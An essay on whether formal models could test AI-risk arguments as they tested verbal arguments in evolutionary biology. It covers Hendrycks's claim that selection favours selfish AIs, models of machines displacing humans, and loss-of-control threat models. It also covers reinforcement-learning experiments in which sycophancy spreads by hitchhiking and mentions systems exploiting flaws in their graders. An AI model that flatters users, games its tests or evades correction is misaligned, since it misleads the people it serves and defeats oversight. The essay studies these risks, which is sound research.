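# Disanalogies between evolutionary biology and AI risk as targets of formalization

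## What is being compared, and what a formal model can correct

Evolutionary biology is the study of how populations of living things change over generations. Charles Darwin published its central theory in 1859 without equations. The synthesis of the 1930s and 1940s, which joined that theory to the study of heredity, rested on the mathematics of R. A. Fisher, Sewall Wright and J. B. S. Haldane. Biologists have since turned many verbal arguments into formal models. A verbal argument is an explanation or prediction stated in words, whose assumptions and inferences nobody has written as mathematics. A formal model is a mathematical or computational description with explicit assumptions, from which a researcher derives conclusions. Some of these translations showed that an explanation that had seemed sound for years did not follow from its premises, or needed a premise that nobody had mentioned.

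Research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also relies on verbal arguments, including the argument that such systems could escape human control. Critics and some of the researchers have asked for formal models of these arguments too. Whether such models would help as they did in biology depends on why they worked there and on what kind of mistake a model can reveal.

An allele is one version of a gene. Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type of organism. Natural selection is the change in a population that results when types with heritable differences leave different numbers of offspring. Suppose that carriers of one allele leave 1.1 offspring on average, that everyone else leaves 1.0, and that offspring always inherit the parent's allele. If the allele starts in 10% of the population, it reaches 10.9% after one generation and half after about 23 generations,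 without any organism having to aim at this result.

Developers train many AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, which *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes as trial-and-error learning in which an agent acts, observes rewards or punishments, and adjusts. The reward is a score for an action or output. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions or outputs, and training changes the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Misalignment is a mismatch between what the resulting system pursues and what its developers or users intended.

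Selection can correspond to more than one process in AI development. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training a single system to the growth of a single organism. It suggests that survival and reproduction more closely resemble what happens when developers, consumers and regulators decide which models to use, copy or ban.

### Hendrycks's argument and Cowen's reply

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks built an argument about AI risk on those choices. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competing companies and militaries will adopt whichever agents perform best, at the expense of safety. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. He concludes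 that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

For the first premise, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three, since developers build many different agents, base new ones on old ones, and imitate the successful ones. Hendrycks adds that the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations, contains nothing specific to biology. He supports the second premise by comparing an agent that never breaks the law with one whose only constraint is to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and firms will prefer it. Kinship and reciprocity sustain altruism among animals, but Hendrycks expects neither to protect humans from AIs.

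An older argument, instrumental convergence, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a population. It holds that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as resources or survival, because these help with almost any goal. Theorems about power-seeking formalize one version of it. The two arguments can lead to different predictions. The older one is often illustrated with an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, but Hendrycks thinks such an AI would fare badly among rivals that are not obsessed with paperclips.

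The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks's paper in April 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and said he could not see how the paper supported so much pessimism. He noted that evolutionary biology, like economics, is full of models, and asked why they were not applied here. He named two ideas that any model should include. At least in the early days, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. People can also offer AIs principal-agent contracts, in which an employer ties rewards to results so that the worker gains from doing the job well.

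The first of these ideas targets the weakest step in the argument. Boudry and Friederich make the same point in *The Selfish Machine?* using domestication. Breeders also choose which animals reproduce, and they often choose docile ones, so a population can satisfy Lewontin's conditions without becoming selfish in any worrying sense. They do accept that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Hendrycks had anticipated something like this objection, and argues in his paper's appendix that humans "in control" mostly choose what competition forces them to choose, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection matters little. Both positions are coherent as verbal arguments, but neither indicates how strong human preferences would have to be, or how well people would have to judge the AIs they pick, before one outcome gave way to the other.

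### What a proof-of-concept model tests

Evolutionary biologists build proof-of-concept models to test whether a verbal argument's conclusion follows from its assumptions. They do not expect these models to predict measurements. In *Not Just a Theory*, Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014) place proof-of-concept models at the abstract end of a range. At the other end are quantitative models, such as models of DNA substitution, which incorporate the chemistry of DNA and which researchers fit to sequence data to infer how species are related.

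Biologists often ask theorists how they would test a mathematical model of a verbal hypothesis. Servedio et al. answer that the model is itself the test. The theorist writes the hypothesis's assumptions as mathematics, derives their consequences and compares these with the verbal predictions. If the two differ, that form of the hypothesis is wrong. Servedio et al. therefore argue that a derivation can be as strong a test of a verbal hypothesis as an elegant experiment.

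A formal model can test a hypothesis only if it translates the hypothesis faithfully. Some assumptions, called critical, define the hypothesis, and a model that gets them wrong tests a different one. Others, such as an infinitely large population, only keep the mathematics manageable, and the theorist has to make sure that they are not producing the result.

### An example: altruism among neighbours

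Servedio and colleagues give the example of altruism, which in biology means helping others to one's own detriment. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton suggested that altruism could evolve more easily in a "viscous" population, one whose members stay near their birthplace. Neighbours there are often relatives, so a gene for helping neighbours tends to help copies of itself. According to the paper, biologists then assumed for a long time, often without giving a reason, that limited dispersal was enough on its own to favour altruism.

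*Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) counts the offspring gained and lost through helping. In the simplest version, females reproduce asexually on patches that hold N breeders each. A helpful act takes c offspring from the actor and adds b offspring across the patch, of which b/N are the actor's own. The mothers then die. Each daughter stays on her patch with probability s and otherwise moves to a distant one, and the daughters on each patch compete for its N breeding places.

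Let R be the average relatedness of a female to the offspring born on her patch, on a scale from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. The act removes c offspring of relatedness 1 and adds b offspring of relatedness R. It also makes the patch more crowded. Of the b − c additional offspring, a fraction s stay at home and displace others from breeding places. A fraction s of those displaced were born on the same patch, and these have relatedness R to the actor. The net effect on the gene is

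$$W = -c + bR - s^2(b-c)R$$

and the gene spreads if W is positive. The verbal argument had only the first two terms. With those alone, helping spreads whenever b/c exceeds 1/R, so anything that raises relatedness makes altruism easier.

But R depends on s as well. Two offspring born on a patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. Otherwise their mothers were both born there with probability s², and in that case have relatedness R themselves:

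$$R = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,s^2R$$

Putting this into the condition W > 0 makes s disappear altogether. What remains is b/N > c. With four breeders to a patch, the numbers come out like this:

| Probability of staying (s) | Relatedness (R) | b/c must exceed, without the crowding term | b/c must exceed, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 2.08 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 4 |

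Staying at home more than doubles relatedness but doesn't change whether helping spreads, because the relatives who receive the help are also the competitors who lose out from it. The actor's own share of the benefit is b/N, so helping spreads only when she gets back more than she gives up, which makes it hardly altruistic.

*Altruism in viscous populations revisited* (Whitlock and Van Dyken 2011) argued that the two effects do not cancel exactly even in a population of separate patches. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (Kanwal and Gardner 2022) dropped Taylor's assumption that everyone leaves with the same fixed probability. If individuals can respond to crowding, selection favours those that leave crowded patches more readily. Every patch then retains the same number of individuals, and the surplus that altruism produces moves away instead of competing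 with relatives. Limited dispersal then does promote altruism, as Hamilton suggested, given a premise about dispersal that his verbal version lacked.

### The logical check and the empirical check

Taylor's result and Kanwal and Gardner's are both valid derivations from different assumptions, so they do not conflict. Neither can establish how the members of a particular species disperse, which has to be observed.

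A logical check of a model tests whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and it needs no data. An empirical check uses data to test whether the assumptions or predictions hold for the target system, the real or possible thing that the modeller wants to describe. Servedio and colleagues compare modelling with experiments, which is fair for the logical check but not for the empirical one. As they acknowledge, only empirical work can show which assumptions nature commonly meets, and a model has no biological meaning without support for its critical assumptions. If a prediction fails, the target system does not meet the assumptions, but the derivation is still valid.

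In good cases, checking an argument's logic with a model leads to a check against evidence. Male stalk-eyed flies carry their eyes on long stalks, and females prefer the males with the longest. Some males carry a "driving" X chromosome, which passes to more than half of their offspring. Researchers proposed that long stalks marked a Y chromosome that resists this drive. A model showed that females with the preference would have lower fitness than indifferent females, so the preference would not evolve. Further modelling showed that it could evolve if the genes for long stalks sat close to a non-driving version of the X-chromosome gene. Researchers then found new genetic evidence of this kind of linkage.

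Cowen asked for both checks at different times. In the Marginal Revolution post, he wanted two assumptions put into a model to see whether Hendrycks's conclusion would still follow, which is a logical check. He went further on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023, in a passage that *Modeling p doom with TrojanGDP* quotes, citing as examples the models of covid and climate change, which researchers have "tested against data".

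Ely and Szentes (2024) soon responded to the request for a logical check. Their *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* models an economy in which firms buy machines for profit and each machine's software divides its output between consumer goods and new machines. Small coding errors create machines that favor making more machines. If buyers can read the software perfectly, low prices drive those machines out. If buyers have only noisy signals of performance, however accurate, a small enough error gains more in reproduction than it loses in price, and the only stable outcome leaves humans with nothing to consume. So letting humans choose which machines to buy does not guarantee a good result. The threat in this model comes from machines that assist people in production, whereas Hendrycks had machines competing with people.

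In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen wrote of an earlier draft, "We finally have a model of some of these claims," and suggested including rising costs of production and a richer set of contracts. This disagreement is more useful than the one in April because someone can change the disputed assumptions and rerun the model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) has since modeled something close to Cowen's first idea, with human responses affecting how AIs reproduce.

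There is a case against formalizing AI risk at all. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* recalls why people worried about AI mostly ignored Cowen's call for a formal model: the argument seemed too plain to need one, and a modeller has enough freedom to get any answer. The post then adds to a textbook market one AI that can kill all the other traders and take their goods, and proves that the AI can never do better by sparing them. The post concedes that this feels almost like cheating. The derivation is sound, but most sceptics doubt the assumption that an AI could kill everyone else and take their goods, and checking the derivation does not test that assumption.

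### Four conditions that may have helped biology

Besides good mathematicians, biology had four features that plausibly helped its models correct its arguments. These features do not all bear on the same check.

Biologists have populations to observe. Veit (2025) points out in *Modelling Evolution* that microbes evolve fast enough for researchers to watch in the laboratory, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, cites microbial experiments that tested predictions of mathematical evolutionary theory. Observable populations are needed only to test a model empirically, so Taylor's algebra would be valid even if no viscous population had ever existed.

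A transmission rule is the rule by which traits pass from one generation, or one version of a system, to the next. In biology these rules are also fairly stable, so what a researcher learns about inheritance in one experiment still applies in the next. This stability helps researchers test a model against evidence. If the real rule changed after they measured it, a derivation from the assumed rule would still be valid, but the measurement would be of little use for prediction.

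The logical and empirical checks both depend on agreed state variables, which are the quantities whose present values a model uses to compute what happens next. In population genetics, the usual state variable is the frequency of an allele. A logical check cannot start until someone has chosen these variables, and when two camps choose differently, each can object that the other has modelled the wrong argument. Observers need the same agreement to know what to measure.

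Decades of iteration also help both checks. Taylor's model came twenty-eight years after Hamilton's suggestion, and Kanwal and Gardner's came thirty years after that. For the logical check, theorists had time to find the premises taken for granted in earlier models. The empirical check gained from the observations that accumulated, such as those of stalk-eyed flies, which led theorists to re-examine their assumptions.

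## Testing predictions on observable populations

Biologists could test some of their models because they had populations to count. Two of the best-known cases concern the proportion of sons among wasps and the colour of a British moth. Testing took decades in both cases, and the evidence supports the predicted direction better than the exact size.

### Hamilton's prediction about sons and daughters

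Most animals produce sons and daughters in roughly equal numbers. R. A. Fisher's explanation is that a newborn of the rarer sex can expect more offspring. If males are scarce, parents who tend to have sons get more grandchildren, so genes for having sons spread until the shortage ends.

Hamilton (1967) pointed out that this argument assumes males compete for mates across the whole population. But in many small insects, a few mothers lay eggs on one host, such as a fly pupa, the offspring mate there, and only the mated daughters leave. The sons of one mother then compete largely with each other, which biologists call local mate competition. Extra sons are partly wasted, so mothers should produce more daughters.

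His model gives a number. Suppose n mothers share a host and lay equally many eggs. All but one produce a fraction x of sons, and the exception produces a fraction y. Measure her success by her daughters plus the matings her sons obtain. Counting in units of one brood, the host holds S = y + (n − 1)x males and n − S females, and her sons get a share y/S of the matings. Her success is therefore

$$W = (1-y) + \frac{y}{S}(n-S) = 1 - 2y + \frac{ny}{S}$$

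Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives n(n − 1)x/S² = 2. At the ratio from which no mother gains by departing, y equals x and S equals nx, so

$$x = \frac{n-1}{2n}$$

The predicted proportion of sons approaches Fisher's one half as the number of mothers grows and is zero for a single mother, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters.

The formula needs a correction for wasps. Their males develop from unfertilized eggs and their females from fertilized ones, so inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons, which further favours daughters. Hamilton simulated this kind of inheritance with two mothers to a host and found that the best fraction of sons was between 0.205 and 0.215. He wrote that he did not understand why it fell below a quarter. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex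 Ratio*, derived the equilibrium for both this kind of inheritance and the ordinary kind. The correction for wasps multiplies the original formula by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1), which for two mothers gives 3/14, within Hamilton's simulated range.

| Mothers on the host (n) | Fraction of sons, original formula | Fraction of sons, corrected for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.214 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.379 |

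All of this only checks the logic. For evidence, Hamilton listed more than two dozen insects and mites in which siblings usually mate and males are scarce. A list of species with both features cannot show that the features go together, but his comparison of bark beetles comes closer. In one species that appears to mate before leaving the nest, an earlier survey found 21 males among 196 beetles. In a related species whose young disperse before mating, it found 26 among 58. Other bark beetles disperse first and then form groups of several females with one male, and about half of their young are also male. So males are not scarce simply because one male can mate with many females. At least one beetle species did not fit the pattern. About a third of its young were male, although fewer than 1% of the females mated before dispersing.

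### Wasps on fly pupae and in figs

The wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* suits experiments on this theory. According to *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, the males cannot fly and stay near where they emerge, and an egg becomes an adult in about two weeks. Hamilton already had results from one experiment on the species, in which females that met both an already parasitized host and other wasps laid 59% sons, against 20% among the controls. He conceded that this matched his theory only in direction, since in that theory a mother's best response to another mother's brood of equal size is never more than a quarter sons.

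Broods are often unequal, though, and John Werren built his 1980 test on that. He let a second female lay on a pupa that another had already used, and took the two from strains with different eye colours, so that he could assign each offspring to its mother. Hamilton's accounting extends to this case. Let the first brood have size 1 and contain a sons, and let the second have size T. The second mother does best with

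$$m = \sqrt{\frac{a(1+T)}{2}} - a$$

sons, or with nothing but sons if m exceeds T. Suppose a tenth of the first brood is male. A second brood of the same size should then be about 22% male, one half the size 35%, and one a fifth of the size 72%. A very small second brood should be all sons, as University of Maryland's *Parasitoid Sex Ratios* also explains, because those few males will find many unrelated females to mate with.

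This prediction is hard to meet because it specifies a whole curve, and the same species can appear anywhere along it. Werren's wasps followed the curve closely on average, although individual broods scattered around it. Later experiments have fit the theory less well, and *Sex ratios under asymmetrical local mate competition in the parasitoid wasp* (2006) reports results for the same species that do not always support it quantitatively.

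Fig wasps allow the test in nature. A female squeezes into a fig through a tiny opening, lays her eggs in its flowers and usually dies inside. A researcher can open the fig and count the dead mothers and their sons and daughters. Allen Herre did this in 1985 with Panamanian species that differ in how often mothers share a fig, which gave him a second prediction to test. In species whose mothers are usually alone, siblings usually mate, so the population is more inbred and even mothers who share a fig should have a lower proportion of sons. In his version of the formula, the wasp correction depends on the typical number of mothers in the species, and the rest depends on the number in the particular fig. For a fig with two mothers, it predicts about 18% sons if the typical number is 1.16 and 23% if it is 3.25. As predicted, Herre found a higher proportion of sons where more mothers shared a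 fig, and a lower proportion in the more inbred species at the same number of mothers.

The exact values fitted less well. In the same year, Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II*, found strong support for the direction of the effect but consistently fewer males than earlier models predicted. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) reviewed later evidence in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*. With two mothers in the fig, 16 of 24 species had fewer sons than predicted, with an average shortfall of 1.5 percentage points. With three mothers, 17 of 20 species had fewer sons than predicted, and the average shortfall was 4.3 points. They argue that current theory makes no explicit, testable prediction for lone mothers, because nobody knows exactly how many males are enough to mate with all the females and dig them a way out.

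A shortfall of 1.5 percentage points has little effect on a mother's success. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that in a two-mother fig where the ideal is 45 sons among 210 eggs, any number from 42 to 48 keeps a mother within 0.1% of the best possible success. The average error with two mothers is about as large as that margin. By contrast, a lone mother who switches from half sons to a tenth gets 90 daughters per hundred eggs instead of 50, a gain of 80%. Selection for a bias toward daughters is therefore much stronger than selection for the exact ideal ratio.

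Researchers who interrupted egg-laying found that fig wasps lay most of their sons first, so the proportion of sons can rise just because a mother lays fewer eggs. A mother who lays 10 sons and then 90 daughters when alone would have 20% sons if a rival filled half the fig and left her room for only 50 eggs. That is close to the predicted 21%, even though she did not respond to the rival. Egg order can't fully explain the pattern, because Greeff and Kjellberg describe 13 species in which mothers also lay more sons when other mothers are present. But it makes a rise in the proportion of sons weaker evidence for a finely tuned strategy than it first appeared. Greeff and Kjellberg add that no study of fig wasps has measured how much of the variation in sex ratio is heritable.

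Even the count of mothers can be wrong, because some females leave the fig after laying and some figs contain two wasp species that look alike. Because more figs were always available, biologists could find these problems by opening more of them and, later, by genotyping the offspring.

### Selection on the peppered moth

The peppered moth has a pale speckled form and a dark form produced by one dominant allele. During the nineteenth century, the dark form went from a rarity to nearly the whole population in parts of industrial Britain. J. B. S. Haldane asked in 1924 how strong selection must have been to cause this change.

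His reasoning can be reconstructed in a few lines. Let pale moths leave a fraction k fewer offspring than dark ones, and let u be the ratio of pale alleles to dark alleles. Over t generations, starting from u₀ and ending at uₜ, the theory gives approximately

$$kt = \ln\frac{u_0}{u_t} + \frac{1}{u_t} - \frac{1}{u_0}$$

If dark moths rose from 1% to 99% of the population, u fell from about 198 to 1/9, and the right-hand side is about 16.5. Over about fifty generations, at one a year, that gives a k of about 0.33. This means pale moths left about a third fewer offspring than dark moths, or equivalently that dark moths left about half as many again as pale ones. Most biologists of the time expected selection in nature to be far weaker.

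The formula turns any rise in frequency into a value of k, whatever caused the rise, so this estimate did not test the explanation that birds more easily spot pale moths on sooty bark. Testing it required measuring survival directly, which Bernard Kettlewell did in the 1950s by releasing marked moths and recapturing the survivors. In a polluted wood near Birmingham, he recovered about twice as large a share of the dark moths as of the pale ones. In an unpolluted wood in Dorset, he recovered a larger share of the pale moths.

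Critics later objected to the methods of experiments like these. Researchers had put moths on tree trunks, where they were said to rest only rarely, released them at unnaturally high densities, and sometimes pinned up dead ones. Michael Majerus designed a larger experiment to meet these objections but died before publishing it. Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his data in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012).

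By then the air was cleaner and the dark form was disappearing, so the theory predicted that dark moths would now fare worse. Over six years, Majerus released 4,864 moths in a Cambridgeshire garden, fewer than ten per hectare each night, and let them settle on branches. If a moth was missing four hours after sunrise, he counted it as eaten.

| Year | Pale moths released | Pale moths eaten | Dark moths released | Dark moths eaten |
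|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 706 | 23% | 101 | 31% |
| 2003 | 731 | 28% | 82 | 29% |
| 2004 | 751 | 17% | 53 | 32% |
| 2005 | 763 | 22% | 58 | 31% |
| 2006 | 774 | 19% | 34 | 18% |
| 2007 | 797 | 20% | 14 | 29% |

Cook and colleagues estimate that a dark moth's chance of surviving the day was 9% lower than a pale moth's, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 16%. No single year's data would have been conclusive, and in 2006 the dark moths survived slightly better. The overall share of moths eaten varied significantly between years, but the extra risk to dark moths did not. Majerus saw birds of nine species eat about a quarter of the moths that disappeared. While climbing the trees, he also found 135 wild moths, 35% of them on trunks, so the old experiments had not been so unnatural. In a separate test, bats showed no significant preference for either form.

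Moths live for several days, so a daily difference of this size is enough to explain the local decline, which implies selection of about 10–20% per generation. The experiment supports the mechanism Haldane had left open, in conditions where that mechanism should make dark moths decline rather than spread. It does not confirm his figure, which was an estimate of the advantage of dark moths in a sooty district a century earlier.

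Both programmes depended on having many separate broods, figs or released moths, so that one odd result could not decide the question. The supposed cause also varied, since some figs held one mother and others several, and some bark was sooty and some clean. Observers could count the outcomes without first agreeing on a theory of them, because they only had to record whether a wasp was male or female, or whether a moth was still on its branch.

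### Decades of theory without data

In *The Genetic Basis of Evolutionary Change* (1974), Lewontin described population genetics before the 1960s as a rich and powerful theory with almost no suitable facts to work on. Theorists had equations for the frequencies of alleles at any gene, but most genetic differences are invisible from outside, so for nearly all genes nobody could measure those frequencies in a wild population. The peppered moth was an exception because its alleles show on its wings.

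The theory still accomplished a good deal during those years by removing objections to natural selection. Many biologists had thought that Mendel's discrete units of heredity could not explain traits such as height, which vary smoothly. Fisher showed in 1918 that many genes of small effect would produce this kind of variation, along with the observed resemblance between relatives. The mathematics also showed that even weak selection can change a population quickly by geological standards. If carriers of an allele leave just 1% more offspring, in the simplest model it goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations. A logical check was enough to show that the objections did not follow from the facts of heredity.

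The same arithmetic explains why facts were so hard to get. If about half the animals of each form survive, a field worker would need roughly 80,000 of each to detect a 1% difference in survival at even two standard errors. Haldane's moth was informative because selection on it was unusually strong.

The theory also could not predict how much genetic variation natural populations contain. Hermann Muller thought that individuals carry two identical copies of almost every gene because selection removes inferior versions, while Theodosius Dobzhansky thought that selection often preserves different versions side by side. Both views were consistent with the equations. Fisher and Wright likewise disagreed for decades about the importance of random changes in small populations, although they shared nearly all of their mathematics.

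In 1966 Lewontin and John Hubby used electric fields to separate variants of proteins from fruit flies, and found that about 30% of the genes they examined varied within a typical population. That was much more than Muller's view had led people to expect. But it didn't prove Dobzhansky right either, because Motoo Kimura soon proposed that most such variation makes no difference to fitness. Lewontin complained that even with plentiful new data, biologists couldn't use the theory to choose between the explanations, partly because the quantities they needed were too hard to measure.

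The populations had existed all along, but testing the theory on them also required someone to invent a way to measure what it described. AI research is young, and its current shortage of measurements does not distinguish it from biology in 1930. A better comparison is whether the relevant cases exist at all for a new method to measure.

### Cases of AI catastrophe and cases of its parts

Predictions about an AI catastrophe itself can't be tested on an observable population. Humans have never permanently lost control to an AI system, and it would be unethical to cause such a loss in order to study it. A single case would also leave researchers with nothing to compare it to, even if someone survived to record it.

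Biologists have faced a smaller problem of this kind. In the same paper, Hamilton considered a mutant Y chromosome whose carriers father only sons. The ratio of mutant to normal Y chromosomes doubles every generation. He calculated that if each female has two offspring and one male in a thousand carries the mutant at the start, the expected number of females falls below one in the fifteenth generation and the population dies out. Hamilton noted that such chromosomes may be rarely reported because species prone to them die out before anyone can study them. Counting surviving species would therefore understate the risk of extinction from these chromosomes.

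He could examine the steps. The mosquito *Aedes aegypti* appeared to carry a male-determining gene of this kind, and some crosses produced broods with no females. In some laboratory populations the gene stayed common and the population suffered. In others its effect quickly faded, possibly because genes elsewhere suppressed it. Nobody had watched a wild population go extinct this way, but these observations gave the claim some support beyond the algebra.

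Arguments about AI catastrophe can be divided similarly. A typical one says that a dangerous trait arises in training, survives developers' attempts to correct it, and then leads to disaster. Researchers can count cases of the first step by training many systems, varying the reward or the training tasks, and measuring the trait during training. This meets all three requirements, at least for systems cheap enough to train repeatedly. However, a system that exploits a flaw in its tests may be acting on beliefs about its grader, or may have picked up a narrow habit that happens to score well. As the fig wasps suggest, counting the behaviour alone will not distinguish the two.

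Developers can also observe cases of correction by measuring a trait before and after they try to remove it. The outcomes are harder to count, because a test shows only whether the trait appears under the test's conditions. Hamilton described the same difficulty with his Y chromosome example. A suppressor gene would hide the chromosome's effect and slow its spread without eliminating the chromosome, and all-male broods could return when carriers bred with a population that lacked the suppressor. An experimenter has to vary the conditions to learn whether a trait is gone or only hidden, and may not try the ones that would reveal it.

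The last step, from small harms to a permanent loss of control, is the weakest. Researchers can count small harms, such as a deleted file or a fraudulent transaction, and compare them across systems. Whether such harms would grow that far depends on what the system could do and how people would respond, and small incidents may not cover the relevant range of either.

A further difficulty at every step is that copies of one model are not independent. A million copies all come from one training process, so they count as one case when testing whether training produces a trait. If 300 independent runs showed no sign of a trait, one could conclude with about 95% confidence that it arises in fewer than 1% of such runs, but a million conversations with a single model would not support that conclusion.

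Even so, evidence about the early steps can cap the probability of catastrophe by a given route. If the route requires a certain trait, and the trait arises in at most 1% of runs, then at most 1% of those runs can lead to catastrophe by that route, however dangerous the later steps are. Evidence that the trait is common would be less decisive. If it arose in half of all runs and survived every correction, the argument would be more worrying, but the probability of the last step would still have to be estimated some other way. The 1% bound also covers only runs like those tested, so applying it to a more capable system assumes that the trait is no more likely to arise there.

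## Reinforcement learning runs as observable populations

Reinforcement learning gives researchers a population to study. The population consists of all the answers a language model could give, and each answer's frequency is its probability. Each time a grader has scored a sample of answers, an update to the model makes some answers more common at the expense of others, as natural selection does to alleles, although no answer is born or dies.

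The members of the population in a reinforcement learning run are the outputs of a single system, not the competing AI systems in Hendrycks's argument. But many arguments about AI catastrophe begin with a dangerous trait appearing in training, which is a change in this population.

### The Price equation for training

George Price published an equation in 1970 that describes how natural selection changes gene frequencies. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a language model in training.

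Let an "output" mean a prompt together with one possible answer. Before an update, output i has probability p and a trait score z, which might be 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The update changes the probability to p′ and may change the score to z′. The weight w = p′/p is the factor by which the output becomes more or less common, and it corresponds to relative fitness in biology. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the average weight is exactly 1. The change in the average trait score is

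$$\Delta\bar z=\sum_i p_i'z_i'-\sum_i p_iz_i=\sum_i p_iw_iz_i'-\sum_i p_iz_i$$

Writing z′ as z + Δz, and using the fact that the average weight is 1, splits this into two terms:

$$\Delta\bar z=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}[w\,\Delta z]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The selection term is positive when outputs with high trait scores tend to gain probability. The transmission term measures changes in the scores themselves, as when offspring differ from their parents. This term is zero for traits visible in the text, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model produces it. It can be nonzero for traits that researchers measure from a model's internal activity, because an update can change how the model represents the same text.

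Suppose there are four equally likely outputs, two of which have the trait:

| Output | Trait score | Probability before | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The average trait score rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The average of weight times score is (1.6 + 1.0)/4 = 0.65. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 × 0.50, gives a covariance of 0.15, which accounts for the whole rise. If the update also lowered A's own score from 1 to 0.9, the transmission term would be 0.25 × 1.6 × (−0.1) = −0.04, and the new average would be 0.61.

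The derivation assumes that any output possible after the update was already possible before it. A language model gives every string of text some probability, so the assumption holds in theory. In practice, researchers estimate the terms from samples, and a thousand samples will almost never include an answer with a probability of one in a billion. The estimates can therefore miss a rare trait until training has made it fairly common.

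### Traits that spread by association

A trait that the reward does not target can still spread if outputs with that trait tend to score well. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They compare it to a breeding programme that Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He selected silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

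Their other comparison, the half-metre tail of the male long-tailed widowbird, fits less well. In 1982 Malte Andersson cut the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others, and the males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. So the tail itself helped, rather than just accompanying another quality that females liked. Andersson needed an experiment to show this, because the covariance in the Price equation can be the same whether a trait causes success or only accompanies it.

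Soubki and colleagues began their own experiments with a policy small enough to track exactly, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some answers also had a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The researchers trained the policy for 2,000 updates with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The Price equation reproduced the curve of the trait's frequency in both cases.

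They then studied sycophancy in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." Only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they agreed with the hint. The researchers varied how often the training hints were right, and ran each condition three times for 100 updates. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 new questions, each once with one wrong hint and once with another. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

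| Accuracy of the hints in training | Effect of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|
| No hints | Near zero |
| 10% or 25% | Near zero |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model followed almost every wrong hint |

The Price estimate, averaged over the three runs, differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition. The location of the jump also makes sense, because on a question with four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, while one that is right half the time is worth following for a model that is bad at arithmetic. Hint-following is a little different from a fox's floppy ears, since copying a good hint helps the model get the answer right, and training may have reinforced it for that reason.

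The last experiment tracked traits inside a Qwen model with two billion parameters. The traits were features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. The researchers chose 15 of the 32,768 features: the five whose activity correlated most positively with reward before training, the five whose activity correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation. They then trained the model for 20 updates on school mathematics problems. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active, and those with a negative correlation less active. These changes levelled off after three to five updates, although the model's answers kept improving. Across three runs, the correlation between the predicted and measured changes at each update was 0.98, and the slope of the line relating them was 1.02.

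These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the Price equation follows from the definitions of an average and a covariance. A mismatch could only have come from sampling error or a mistake in the procedure. Werren's wasps, by contrast, tested Hamilton's curve because they could have departed from it. The informative results here are the ones that could have come out differently, such as the jump in sycophancy between 25% and 50% and the link between a feature's initial correlation with reward and the direction in which it later moved.

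The experiments also did not test the transmission term. In the hint experiment it was zero by definition, and in the feature experiment the researchers made it zero by training only the layers above the one they measured. They acknowledge that this restriction may be impractical in realistic training.

### Why the equation does not forecast

Researchers can apply the Price equation only after an update, because computing its weights requires the probabilities that the update produces. Soubki and colleagues therefore call it an accounting mechanism and not a way to forecast a training run. Forecasting requires a further rule that gives the next weights from the model's present state, and a description of that state detailed enough for the rule to work. Biologists call such a description dynamically sufficient.

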